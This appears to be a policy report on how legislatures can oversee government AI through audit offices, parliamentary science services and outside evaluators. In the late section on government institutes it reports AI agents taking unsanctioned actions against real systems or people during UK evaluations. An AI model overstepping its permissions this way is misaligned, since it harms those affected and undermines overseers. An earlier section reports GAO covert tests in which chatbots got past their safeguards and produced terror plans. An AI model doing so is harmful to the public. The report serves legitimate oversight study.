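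OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators had added. It also ran the requests behind 325 responses through its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. Those results may well be accurate, but OpenAI was testing its own product and GAO did not verify them. Members of Congress again had to rely on the company's word about the version that people now use.

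Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, described another disagreement in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Representatives of one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

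Both descriptions can be accurate. A single success disproves a claim that safeguards always hold, however many refusals came before it. It is weak evidence of how often they fail, and GAO did not claim otherwise.

### Testing a benefits system

The benefits committee would need to know how often the software's refusals are wrong. A single wrongful refusal would not justify ending the system, since caseworkers make mistakes too. To estimate the error rate, GAO would have to take a random sample of real refusals and have experienced people decide them again without seeing the software's answer.

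Suppose that about a tenth of refusals are wrong. To estimate that rate to within two percentage points either way, with 95 percent confidence, GAO would need a sample of about 864 refusals (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02²). If a caseworker could decide four files a day, the work would take one caseworker 216 working days, or ten caseworkers about a month. GAO has thousands of employees and could easily manage a project of that size. It would have to find the caseworkers outside the department, or at least choose them itself. It would need only the files, which it has a legal right to see, and not access to the model.

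GAO has tested an eligibility system from the outside before. In 2014 its investigators applied for subsidised health insurance by telephone and online in the names of 12 invented people, and 11 of the applications succeeded. Covert applications are good at finding payments that should not have gone out. They could also find wrongful refusals if the invented claimant plainly qualified. However, the method would suit a simpler benefit better than disability, because disability claims need medical evidence and a few dozen convincing sets of false medical records would be hard to produce.

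The 2026 chatbot tests are therefore encouraging evidence that GAO is willing to test AI, and they show that its investigators can obtain awkward results about powerful companies without permission. They are weaker evidence that GAO could evaluate the software in the benefits case, because they do not show that it can measure error rates in a department's internal system. However, its reviews of airport screening and radiation detectors suggest that it knows how to examine whether government technology works.

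### Agencies that cannot judge what they buy

GAO might not have to do so much testing if agencies did it well themselves. Its purchasing audit gives several reasons to doubt that they do. Officials at all five agencies it examined said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Some said they needed these experts to define what they were buying and to judge suppliers' proposals.

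One of the systems, VA's Automated Decision Support, is quite close to the benefits case. It uses several kinds of AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Officials told GAO that they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise, and that the department's standard contract language for AI was out of date. GAO was studying how agencies buy AI, so it did not set out to measure whether the software assessed claims correctly. Congress therefore has a useful independent account of how VA bought the system, but not of how well it works.

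All five agencies also had difficulty deciding how to test AI, before or after signing a contract. FEMA bought a tool that helps draft plans for reducing disaster damage through an existing contract, because a new one would have taken too long. FEMA could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award under the existing terms. Federal guidance recommends testing with data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resembles the data the tool will process in use. The benefits department could follow that advice by withholding a few thousand old claims from the supplier and testing the tool on them.

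Some of the results were good. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, tests several companies' models and compares the results over time. Officials on Maven, a military project that uses AI to find possible targets in images, had learned to give several suppliers small contracts and try their products before committing to a large contract. Other agencies could copy these reasonable practices if they knew about them.

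Neither VA nor the other agencies had a policy requiring staff to record what they learned, and often staff did not. FEMA officials noticed that their damage-assessment software had trouble telling different kinds of dwellings apart and told the supplier, but they did not write it down. FEMA then continued with the supplier for another 12 months. An auditor who arrived later would have had to find an official who remembered the problem.

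One revocation at VA went smoothly. The department had paid for software called SoKat to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. In January 2023 officials dropped it because it did not improve enough on existing methods to justify the extra cost. Ending it was easy because VA had a working alternative and SoKat had never gone into full use. The legislature in the benefits case has neither advantage. VA officials failed to record the lessons, even though the department was buying other AI tools for suicide prevention.

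GAO recommended that four agencies start collecting such lessons, and all four agreed. GAO acknowledges that the 13 systems, which it chose for variety, do not represent all federal AI, and that much of the report rests on interviews with officials. Officials had little reason to invent a shortage of experts, but they might have been reluctant to say that a project they favoured did not work.

### The tax agency's lost experts

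Another March audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. Of these, 65 did not appear in public inventories because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. A member of Congress who relied on those inventories would have missed about half of the agency's AI uses.

While the number of AI uses at the IRS grew, the agency lost many of the people who understood them. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that, according to the agency's chief information officer, the IRS lost about 40 percent of its IT staff and about 80 percent of its executives in a single year. The research division, one of the heaviest users of AI, lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. Another team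 lost half its staff and two contracts, and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects.

The Treasury Secretary had told Congress that an "AI boom" would partly make up for the IRS staff cuts. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that the IRS might deploy AI without the staff to ensure that it was used responsibly. IRS officials had not worked out which skills they needed or how to replace them.

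Staff cuts can weaken an agency's ability to revoke an AI system in several ways at once. An agency that has lost its AI specialists is less able to notice that a system is failing. If it has also lost the ordinary staff whose work the system took over, stopping the system costs more. The IRS purchasing office shrank by more than 40 percent as well, and officials expected serious delays in signing new contracts and changing old ones. About 80 percent of the agency's AI uses involved a contractor, so a shortage of purchasing staff would slow any attempt to switch suppliers.

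GAO did not measure whether the IRS could go back to doing the work by hand. Its closest evidence was an official's statement that the agency might have to shelve a model that selects tax returns for audit, because it might not have enough staff left to carry out the audits. The benefits case is the reverse, since the software there works without the staff, but both cases depend on a headcount that an auditor can check.

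The Pentagon's independent weapons testers have had a similar problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff cuts in 2025 left the remaining employees with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. A legislature that planned to rely on testing inside the executive would benefit from having an outside body periodically check whether the testers had enough staff.

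### Slow work

GAO's recent work on AI has often been no faster than OTA's typical 18 months to two years.

| Subject | Period of work | Approximate length | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of generative AI | June to October 2024 | 4 months | Interviews with eight companies, public documents |
| Guidance on AI and privacy | July 2024 to March 2026 | 20 months | Panel of 12 experts, comparison with guidance |
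| AI at the IRS | April 2024 to March 2026 | 23 months | Inventory of AI uses, staffing, interviews |
| AI purchasing | October 2024 to April 2026 | 18 months | 44 contracts and agreements, interviews |
| Misuse of chatbots | December 2025 to October 2026 | 10 months | Covert tests, checks by experts |

The report that relied most on the companies was the quickest. The covert tests took about half as long as the privacy and IRS audits, and very little of that time went on testing. Most of it presumably went on planning, checking the results safely and getting comments from the companies. GAO lets the audited party respond, which makes its reports fairer and harder to dismiss but also leaves time for the products to change. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. FEMA had stopped using two of the 13 systems in the purchasing audit by February 2026, two months before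 the report came out.

A benefits committee that knew when the permission would lapse could ask GAO to start two years before that date. It would still want a short repeat of the main test just before the vote.

GAO also has many AI systems to review. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that reported uses of AI at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Even if each member of a 100-person science team could evaluate one system a year alone, the team would need about 11 years to finish the 2024 list, and it has other work to do. Most of the uses are probably minor, such as chatbots for office questions. GAO would have to pick the few used to make important decisions about people, and complaints would be one sensible way to find them.

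### Money and leadership

GAO depends on Congress for its money, as OTA did. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget by 49 percent, from about $812 million to about $415 million. The bill would also have restricted GAO's ability to sue the executive branch for withholding money that Congress had told it to spend. At the time, GAO was finding that the administration had done so unlawfully. The Senate did not agree to the cut, and in November 2025 Congress gave GAO about $812 million again, a small reduction after inflation.

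A House committee was willing to halve an office of about 3,500 people that had embarrassed the president, and a future Senate might agree to such a cut. But GAO kept its funding this time, and it survived a cut of about a quarter by the Congress that closed OTA in 1995. Too many committees use GAO's work for Congress to abolish it lightly, and an office of that size can lose many staff and still function. The AI specialists might be among those cut, though, because GAO must do certain financial audits every year and has no similar duty to test software.

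A lapse in appropriations can also stop GAO's work, regardless of how well it performs. During one lapse, GAO posted a notice that it had shut down its operations and that the law barred most of its staff from working. A shutdown could keep a benefits test from finishing before a vote that depended on it.

The GAO also lacks a permanent head. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown became acting head. To fill the post permanently, a commission of congressional leaders and the senior members of two oversight committees recommends at least three people. The president can ask for more names, then nominates someone for the Senate to confirm. The Comptroller General is very hard to dismiss, because removal requires impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress that cites one of a few listed causes, such as neglect of duty.

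The 15-year term protects whoever holds the job, but it also makes each appointment matter more. The president chooses the person who will audit the president's own administration and several after it. An appointee who disliked testing AI systems or antagonizing the executive could steer GAO away from both for the full term without breaking any rule. Congress's commission and Senate confirmation reduce that risk, though confirmation does so less when the president's party controls the Senate.

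GAO appears to be planning more work on AI. According to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes assessing how the government uses and oversees AI, and whether AI policy and regulation are effective. The plan also calls for faster hiring in data science, AI and cybersecurity. GAO needs these hires because many people have left its internal IT unit. Jennifer Franks, who directs its cybersecurity centre, has acknowledged that resources are tight. On a flat budget, hiring AI specialists would mean hiring fewer people in other roles, and GAO will be competing with AI companies for the same candidates.

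## Science services and audit offices in other parliaments

GAO keeps its scientists and auditors in one office. Most European parliaments divide the work between a science service and an audit office. A European parliamentary committee on benefits would probably ask the science service what automated claims systems can do, and the audit office whether the department it oversees was running one properly.

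### Five science services

OTA considerably influenced Europe's parliamentary science services, but they differ in who chooses the subjects, who does the research and who pays.

| Service | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (UK) | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Its own advisers, with doctoral students on placement | Both Houses of Parliament; mostly outside funders for the students |
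| TAB (Germany) | The Bundestag's research committee | An outside institute under contract | The Bundestag |
| OPECST (France) | The two chambers and their committees | Members of parliament, with a small staff | The two chambers |
| STOA (European Parliament) | A panel of members | Mostly outside contractors | The European Parliament |
| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | Its own board | Its own researchers | Mainly the education ministry |

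The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is the most like an ordinary research department. It typically produces briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review before publication.

The German service is the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag, or TAB). It is unrelated to OTA's former governing board, the Technology Assessment Board, which was also abbreviated TAB. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the German office under contract since 1990. The research committee normally seeks agreement among the parties before it orders a study. This makes the results harder to dismiss as one side's work, but a governing party could presumably stall a study of software that its own ministers had bought.

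In France, members of parliament carry out the investigations themselves. The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST) consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, and a few of them take charge of each inquiry, hold the hearings and sign the report. They can demand documents from state bodies and inspect them on site, much as members who examine ministries' budgets can. This power is an advantage for the benefits committee, because none of the other four services has a comparable one, but it would help less with a private company's servers.

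The members of the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) choose its subjects, and universities or consultancies usually write the studies. The Rathenau Institute sets its own programme and writes for the public as well as for parliament, so it can study a subject that no party wants to raise. But a ministry provides most of its funding, which is awkward for a body that might have to criticise the government's software.

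Fitsilis (2020), in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, argues that parliamentary research services should supply in-depth analysis when legislatures decide how to regulate algorithms. He heads a department in the Greek parliament's research service, so he knows the work but has a stake in it. His proposal mainly concerns writing good rules, the task these services do best.

### Studies without tests

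POST published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare in January 2025. They covered uses such as chatbots that assess or support patients, the state of the evidence, and the ethical and regulatory problems. POST drew on published research and interviews with people in the field. A member who read the briefings would know what to ask about such a chatbot, but POST had not tested one on patients or sample cases.

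OPECST's report on generative AI, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, came out in late November 2024, shortly before France hosted an international summit on AI. A deputy and two senators led the inquiry and made recommendations, some of them for the summit. They relied on hearings and existing research, and did not measure any system's performance. Members who have questioned researchers and companies themselves may be more willing to act on what they learn. But hearings are a poor way to find a system's error rate, because the witnesses who know it best usually work for the provider.

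Both services gave their parliaments the explanations and policy options they wanted. Each employs a few dozen people at most, too few to test every technology it writes about.

### Why Denmark and Flanders closed theirs

The Danish Board of Technology became well known for consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens questioned experts and then wrote a joint report. It was much better at public participation than OTA, which Richard Sclove had criticised on this point. The board was popular abroad, but the Danish government dropped its grant from the 2012 budget, and the staff carried on as a private non-profit foundation that had to find its own money.

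The Flemish Parliament had an institute for society and technology from 2000. It abolished the institute from 1 January 2013 and moved its function and several employees to a Flemish technological research organisation. Amo Houghton had wanted roughly the same for OTA in 1995. The move saved some of the expertise, but the experts no longer worked in a body attached to the parliament, and members who need quick advice may not think to ask an outside organisation.

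Attachment to parliament offers limited protection. The Flemish institute belonged to a parliament and the Danish board depended on a grant from the executive's budget, yet both lost their official role within about a year of each other. It seems to help more if somebody would miss the service at once, as with CBO. French members would be abolishing their own posts if they closed OPECST. POST started in 1989 with donated money, and Parliament took over the funding only after members had found it useful. TAB's contract comes up for renewal every few years, but the Karlsruhe institute has other work and could keep its experts if the Bundestag let the contract lapse. With so few cases, these explanations are only plausible guesses.

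### How the Dutch auditors check an algorithm

Audit offices have gone further than science services in examining systems that agencies already use. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is the country's supreme audit institution and not a judicial court, has published more of this work than most audit offices.

The Dutch had a strong reason to start early, because their tax office had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found algorithms had played a key part.

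In *Understanding algorithms* (January 2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that complex automated systems needed better scrutiny than ministers were giving them. The government had no common list of basic requirements, so the auditors wrote one after consulting many public bodies. The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as who may change the software, and it includes ethical questions in all four areas.

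In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe how they and their colleagues at the court apply it. Auditors read the agency's documents and interview its staff, then rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. A control might be a rule that only a few named employees can alter the code. They then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means a high risk unless the context or another safeguard justifies a lower rating. The auditors use these ratings to decide whether the agency meets the requirements and, if it doesn't, whether to record a formal shortcoming against the minister.

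Like GAO's framework, this mostly checks what the agency did rather than how the system performs. An agency could have excellent controls and still use software that applies the wrong rule to every claimant.

### Nine algorithms

The court used the framework in a 2022 audit of nine algorithms. It picked ones that were in use, mattered to people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems, so the results say little about Dutch government software in general. The full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) (the court's Dutch name), gives these verdicts:

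| What the algorithm does | Technically | Role | Met the requirements? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Simple | Supports staff | Yes | |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Simple | Supports staff | Yes | |
| Assesses medical fitness to drive | Simple | Decides some cases | Yes | |
| Assesses housing benefit | Simple | Decides some cases | No | IT controls |
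| Assesses state pensions | Simple | Decides some cases | No | IT controls |
| Screens claims for Covid business support | Simple | Decides some cases | No | IT controls |
| Checks whether a migrant is already registered | Simple | Supports staff | No | Several areas |
| Checks passport photographs | Complex | Supports staff | No | Several areas |
| Predicts where crime will occur | Complex | Supports staff | No | Several areas |

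Unlike the software in the benefits case, none of the nine was both technically complex and able to decide cases. The four that could decide cases used fairly simple rules and sent any claim that did not meet all the conditions to an official. The court's experience with them may therefore make the benefits software look easier to audit than it would be.

An agency failed if the auditors found a high remaining risk on even one important point. The housing benefit office, for example, could not show that only the right employees had access to the algorithm and its data. Misuse of that access could have serious consequences, but the finding is not evidence that the office was paying the wrong people.

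The passport-photo tool raised a more fundamental problem because agency staff could not see which characteristics of a photograph it used. They therefore could not check whether it still worked as intended or rejected some groups' photographs more often. The agency had hired an outside supplier to develop and run the tool, under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The auditors called the tool a black box. Elsewhere, agencies let the auditors inspect the models, and they could usually explain in outline how the models worked.

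The court also found that most of the agencies did not check for bias and did not routinely employ people who could. It therefore could not rule out that some of the algorithms treated certain groups worse than others. This was a fair conclusion from the evidence, but members of parliament still did not know whether the algorithms were biased. Comparing real outcomes between groups would have come closer to answering that question.

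### What passing meant

An algorithm can meet every basic requirement even when the government has no data on its results. One of the three that passed compares government records and alerts municipalities when someone on welfare may be receiving too much. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of questions from a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives with the government's answers, members asked how often municipalities acted on these alerts and how often the alerts were correct. The government had no figures for either.

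The agency that assesses medical fitness to drive could provide more information. It periodically checks samples of the algorithm's decisions and, according to the government, had found no defects. The task is fairly similar to the disability case, since the software applies rules to medical information from doctors, and an official reviews the case before anyone loses the right to drive. Because the agency did its own checking, an outside auditor could usefully confirm the claim with a separate sample.

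The Covid business scheme lay somewhere in between. Its software automatically approved low-risk applications, often with payment within five days, and sent the rest to officials. Staff used their experience to improve later versions but had not analysed the differences between what firms claimed and what they received. The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that nobody had established whether the scheme was accepting and rejecting the right applications, but it did not try to establish this itself.

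### The price of switching one off

The court also looked at two systems it had planned to audit that were no longer running. From 2013 the benefits office had used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check by hand. The office stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality had been discriminatory. The office then needed more people to check applications, because the model had picked out those most likely to contain errors.

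The other was a 2019 trial of software to detect possible misuse of personal care budgets. The results were promising, but the minister ended the trial because using the software nationally would have required a change in the law. By early 2022 the government still had not decided whether to seek that change. Officials continued to do much of the work manually and missed some warnings of misuse.

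This is useful evidence about the fallback, which most reviews of AI leave out. However, the court did not quantify either loss, and a legislature would need those figures. Members might accept needing six extra officials to end discrimination, but ask for a corrected model instead if the number were six hundred.

### After the bad results

None of the six agencies that failed responded by switching off its algorithm. The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' technology and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the agencies fixed the problems. They said it was, and she accepted their answers. This was quick and perhaps sensible, since housing benefit and pensions had to continue, but the officers worked for the departments that ran the systems.

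Some of the agencies disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The justice ministry told the Tweede Kamer that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and that many of the others existed but lacked paperwork. It also asked why a simple search tool for migrants' records should count as high risk. These points are reasonable, and they reflect a weakness in judging systems mainly by their documents, since an agency can always say that it did the work but failed to write it down.

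The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) was police software that predicted where crime would occur. The auditors worried that if officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the historical data would send them back there. The ministry replied that most of the data came from crimes that citizens had reported. That is a good answer for burglary, which victims usually report, but it is less convincing for drug dealing, which CAS also covered and which police often discover only by looking for it. Comparing the predictions with and without offences like drug dealing could have settled part of the argument. Instead, the dispute turned to whether the auditors had applied the wrong privacy law, which members took up in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022).

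The police, who had used CAS nationwide since 2017, dropped it in December 2025, more than three and a half years after the audit. The entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the government's public Algorithm Register attributes this to one of the police's own regular evaluations. According to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*, the force said it could not tell how useful the system was because nobody had set clear goals or measurable criteria for success. The audit may have contributed, but the police did not give it as the reason.

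Parliament seems to have had little part in the decision. In *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, El Abassi (2026) asked the justice minister about CAS in February, after a newspaper reported that the police had quietly abandoned it. He asked, among other things, how many people officers had stopped or approached only because of a risk score. That figure would have been much more useful to members while the system was running.

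Journalists got a faster result in 2023, when the police said they would immediately stop using another algorithm, which estimated who was likely to use violence, after the investigative outlet Follow the Money published a critical report on it. PONT Data&Privacy's *Police stop algorithm that predicts who will use force in future* (2023) notes that Marc Schuilenburg, a professor of digital surveillance, had seen the documents behind it, and that the police had never evaluated whether it worked. One case does not show that the press is generally more effective. An algorithm that labels individuals as violent is harder to defend than one that labels streets, and the police could stop using it without delaying a service such as pension payments.

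### What the court did next

The court has audited algorithms every year since 2022. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the court's survey found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, including 120 in regular use. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half. Only 5 percent appeared in the official register, so a member who relied on it to decide what to ask about would have missed nearly all of them.

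In May 2026 the court published another police audit, this time of iTrechter, software that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras and alerts officers to vehicles whose movements fit a profile of criminal behaviour. An officer then decides whether to act. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, an annual audit of the justice ministry, examined 48 risks as they applied to a motorway police team. The police at least partly controlled most of them. A prosecutor had to approve each profile in advance, and no profile could run for more than a year.

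But the police had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law required. The software was also old enough to risk failing beyond repair, and they had been trying to replace it for five years. The team did not record the outcomes of its alerts, so nobody could work out how many led officers to a crime and how many led them to stop an innocent driver. In 2022, the auditors had raised similar concerns about missing results.

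Within three weeks, the House committee on digital affairs had sent the court written questions and received answers, which appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Members learned that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking profile catches one group more than others. They also learned that for about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data. When members asked whether the cameras complied with privacy law, the court replied that it had examined only iTrechter. Sending written questions is a practical way for legislators to use an audit office, because they get specific answers soon after the report and learn what the auditors did not check.

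Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen say that the audits were a wake-up call for agencies and led some to greatly improve their privacy records. Both work for the court, so they are partly assessing their own success. The Dutch data protection authority, however, wrote in its annual report for 2023, as quoted by Dutch News, that "very little has changed" since the inquiry into the childcare scandal. Both assessments could be right, since better records in the audited agencies would do little for the many systems that nobody had audited.

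### Britain and Norway

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) has mostly studied how well the government is preparing for AI. Its 2024 survey of public bodies found that 37 percent of respondents had deployed AI. The Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that takes up the NAO's reports, then questioned senior officials and warned in March 2025 that old computer systems and poor data would hinder the government's use of AI. It also criticized departments for having published only 33 entries in the government's register of algorithmic tools by January. By convention, an opposition MP chairs the committee, which partly addresses the concern that a governing majority will protect its own ministers.

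The NAO has come closer to the benefits case through its yearly audit of the Department for Work and Pensions. The department uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The NAO reported in 2023 that the department had limited ability to test whether the model treated some groups unfairly, partly because many claimants do not answer optional questions about themselves. The department kept using the model and promised to report to Parliament on its fairness. An outside evaluator would have had the same difficulty, since even full access to the model would not supply information the department never collected.

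Machine-learning models may once have been rare in government decision-making. The National Audit Office said in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it had not come across many, though it expected more.

In 2024, Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, published an audit of AI in central government that dealt largely with how well ministries were coordinating and supporting its use. The office's checklist, *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, combines the Dutch framework with a guide that Riksrevisjonen helped write. It includes checks on whether an agency reassesses risks at fixed intervals and whether it has considered data preparation and the surrounding IT as well as the algorithm.

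### A shared guide to auditing machine learning

The audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published that guide in 2020 and updated it in 2023. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article in INTOSAI's journal, explains that public auditors had little guidance on the subject. The German audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, says in its *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the five offices drew on their experience with ordinary software projects, their trial audits of machine learning and the scientific literature.

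The guide covers a model's whole life cycle. Auditors begin with the project's purpose and who was responsible for it. They look at where the data came from and whether the agency could lawfully use it, then at how the developers chose, trained and tested the model. Next they examine how the agency runs the model, including whether anyone checks that it stays accurate when new cases differ from the old ones. They also ask whether people can understand its results and whether it treats groups equally.

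In the early steps, an auditor of the benefits software might find that the company had trained its model on claims decided before the eligibility rules changed. In the later steps, the auditor might find that nobody had measured the model's errors since. An auditor could miss the first problem by looking only at the finished software, or the second by looking only at the project documents.

Most audit offices could find the skills needed to use the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a guide for auditors who know some quantitative methods but need not be experts in machine learning. It comes with a catalogue of suggested tests and a spreadsheet that takes auditors through them. The more demanding checks presumably still need a specialist. An ordinary auditor can ask whether the developers kept some data aside for testing, but may not notice that some of the same claimants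 appear in both the training and test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Access is the bigger obstacle. Auditors can check how a project is governed by reading its records and talking to staff. To confirm an error rate, they need the test cases, the correct answers and the model's outputs. To repeat the training, they also need the original data, the code and enough computing power. An agency that built its own model could provide all of this, but one that bought a service might have only the outputs.

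### What falls between the two bodies

A science service might have warned the benefits committee, before it granted the permission, that software trained on past decisions can copy past mistakes. An audit office could report three years later that the department had never tested the software. The committee still wouldn't know how often the software is wrong unless the auditors went beyond checking controls and decided a sample of claims again, as GAO could.

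The underlying model is harder still to examine. Audit offices generally examine public bodies and public spending, so when the Dutch auditors found a black-box system at the passport agency, they told the government to write better contracts. That was the right advice, but it could not make the existing system open to inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute has public specialists who test developers' models, but they work for the executive rather than Parliament.

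Suppose the benefits company builds its software on another developer's language model, and that developer releases an update a month after the audit. The update changes how the software interprets some medical letters, and more people with mental illness are refused benefits. The science service would not be testing the new version, and the audit office might not see the effect until it examines the department's files at its next audit.

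## The case for relying on evaluators outside the legislature

Someone who tests a language model before release could discover that an update misreads certain medical letters and warn the benefits department before any claimant loses money. Audit offices and parliamentary science services cannot do that. People who want legislatures to rely on outside evaluators think elected bodies should pass laws that make others do the testing, then read the results, rather than try to build this capacity themselves.

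The case for outside evaluators is strongest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Testing one properly takes people who understand how developers train such models, a lot of computing power, and material that only the developer holds, such as unreleased versions and internal logs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and mostly made up of people close to the developers. Even a legislature that hired ten of them would still need the developer to give them access. Separate testing would also duplicate work, since fifty state legislatures whose agencies use the same model could share one good evaluation of it.

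Legislatures already rely on outside evaluators for medicines. The US Congress requires drug companies to submit their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rather than testing drugs itself, and since 1992 the companies have paid fees that fund the reviews. The FDA's regime for AI medical devices was the only one of the six arrangements Rost rated to score "strong" on both accountability and the power to correct mistakes. The FDA can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation, and members of Congress benefit from that without having to understand the trials.

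Today's evaluators of frontier AI have much weaker powers than the FDA. They include government institutes, private verifiers licensed by governments, and researchers invited in by AI companies.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the nearest thing to public laboratories for frontier models. Both began in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes and took their current names in 2025. British ministers created the UK institute without legislation. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and FedScoop notes that Congress has never formally authorised it.

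The British institute has had more money than the American one. Its forerunner, a government taskforce, started with £100 million in 2023, and the institute has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

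Public specialists can find problems that an ordinary auditor would miss. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its own tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The disclosure was somewhat embarrassing for the institute, which suggests it is willing to publish unfavourable findings.

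But the institute sees unreleased models only when companies agree to show them. As Rost points out, it cannot demand information, require changes or block a release, and if a company refuses it access, nobody has to tell Parliament. In the United States, an executive order issued in June 2026 asks for early access to AI models, but a later president could withdraw it. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that almost none of their evaluation bodies had any power to act on what they found.

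These institutes also pose a problem for a legislature because they answer to the executive, which may have made the delegation. British ministers changed their institute's mandate twice in 15 months and left out bias and discrimination, which a benefits committee might well want to know about. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director under the draft American bill. A director who found fault with software that another department had just bought would embarrass the administration that appointed them.

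Some members of Congress want to give CAISI a firmer legal basis. In February, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel approved Jay Obernolte's version in June. At a hearing covered by MeriTalk, Obernolte said it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up a new agency. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supported a permanent CAISI at the same hearing but wanted it to concentrate on standards.

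A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not change who gives CAISI orders. To address that, Congress could give the director a fixed term, as the Comptroller General has, and require CAISI to send its results to the relevant committees and tell them whenever a developer refused access. Reporting refusals would cost almost nothing and would at least show members which models nobody outside the company had tested.

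### Verifiers with a licence

Independent verification organisations would move testing, but not licensing, out of the executive's control. Several American states passed laws on these organisations in 2026, and the main ones differ considerably in what they require. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the state laws alongside the federal proposals.

| Measure | Status | Who approves the evaluators | What it requires |
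|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department | Reports on the largest developers at least every six months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No named body | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | Would-be verifiers to obtain state designation by 2028 |
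| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Same agency, which will keep a register | AI auditors to register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers, voluntary for companies |

California's SB 813 gives verifiers official status but doesn't require developers to hire them. Illinois requires audits of large developers by competent, financially independent auditors, but the audits only have to cover catastrophic risks.

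The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed scheme. Its verification rules would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each developer would have to retain a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

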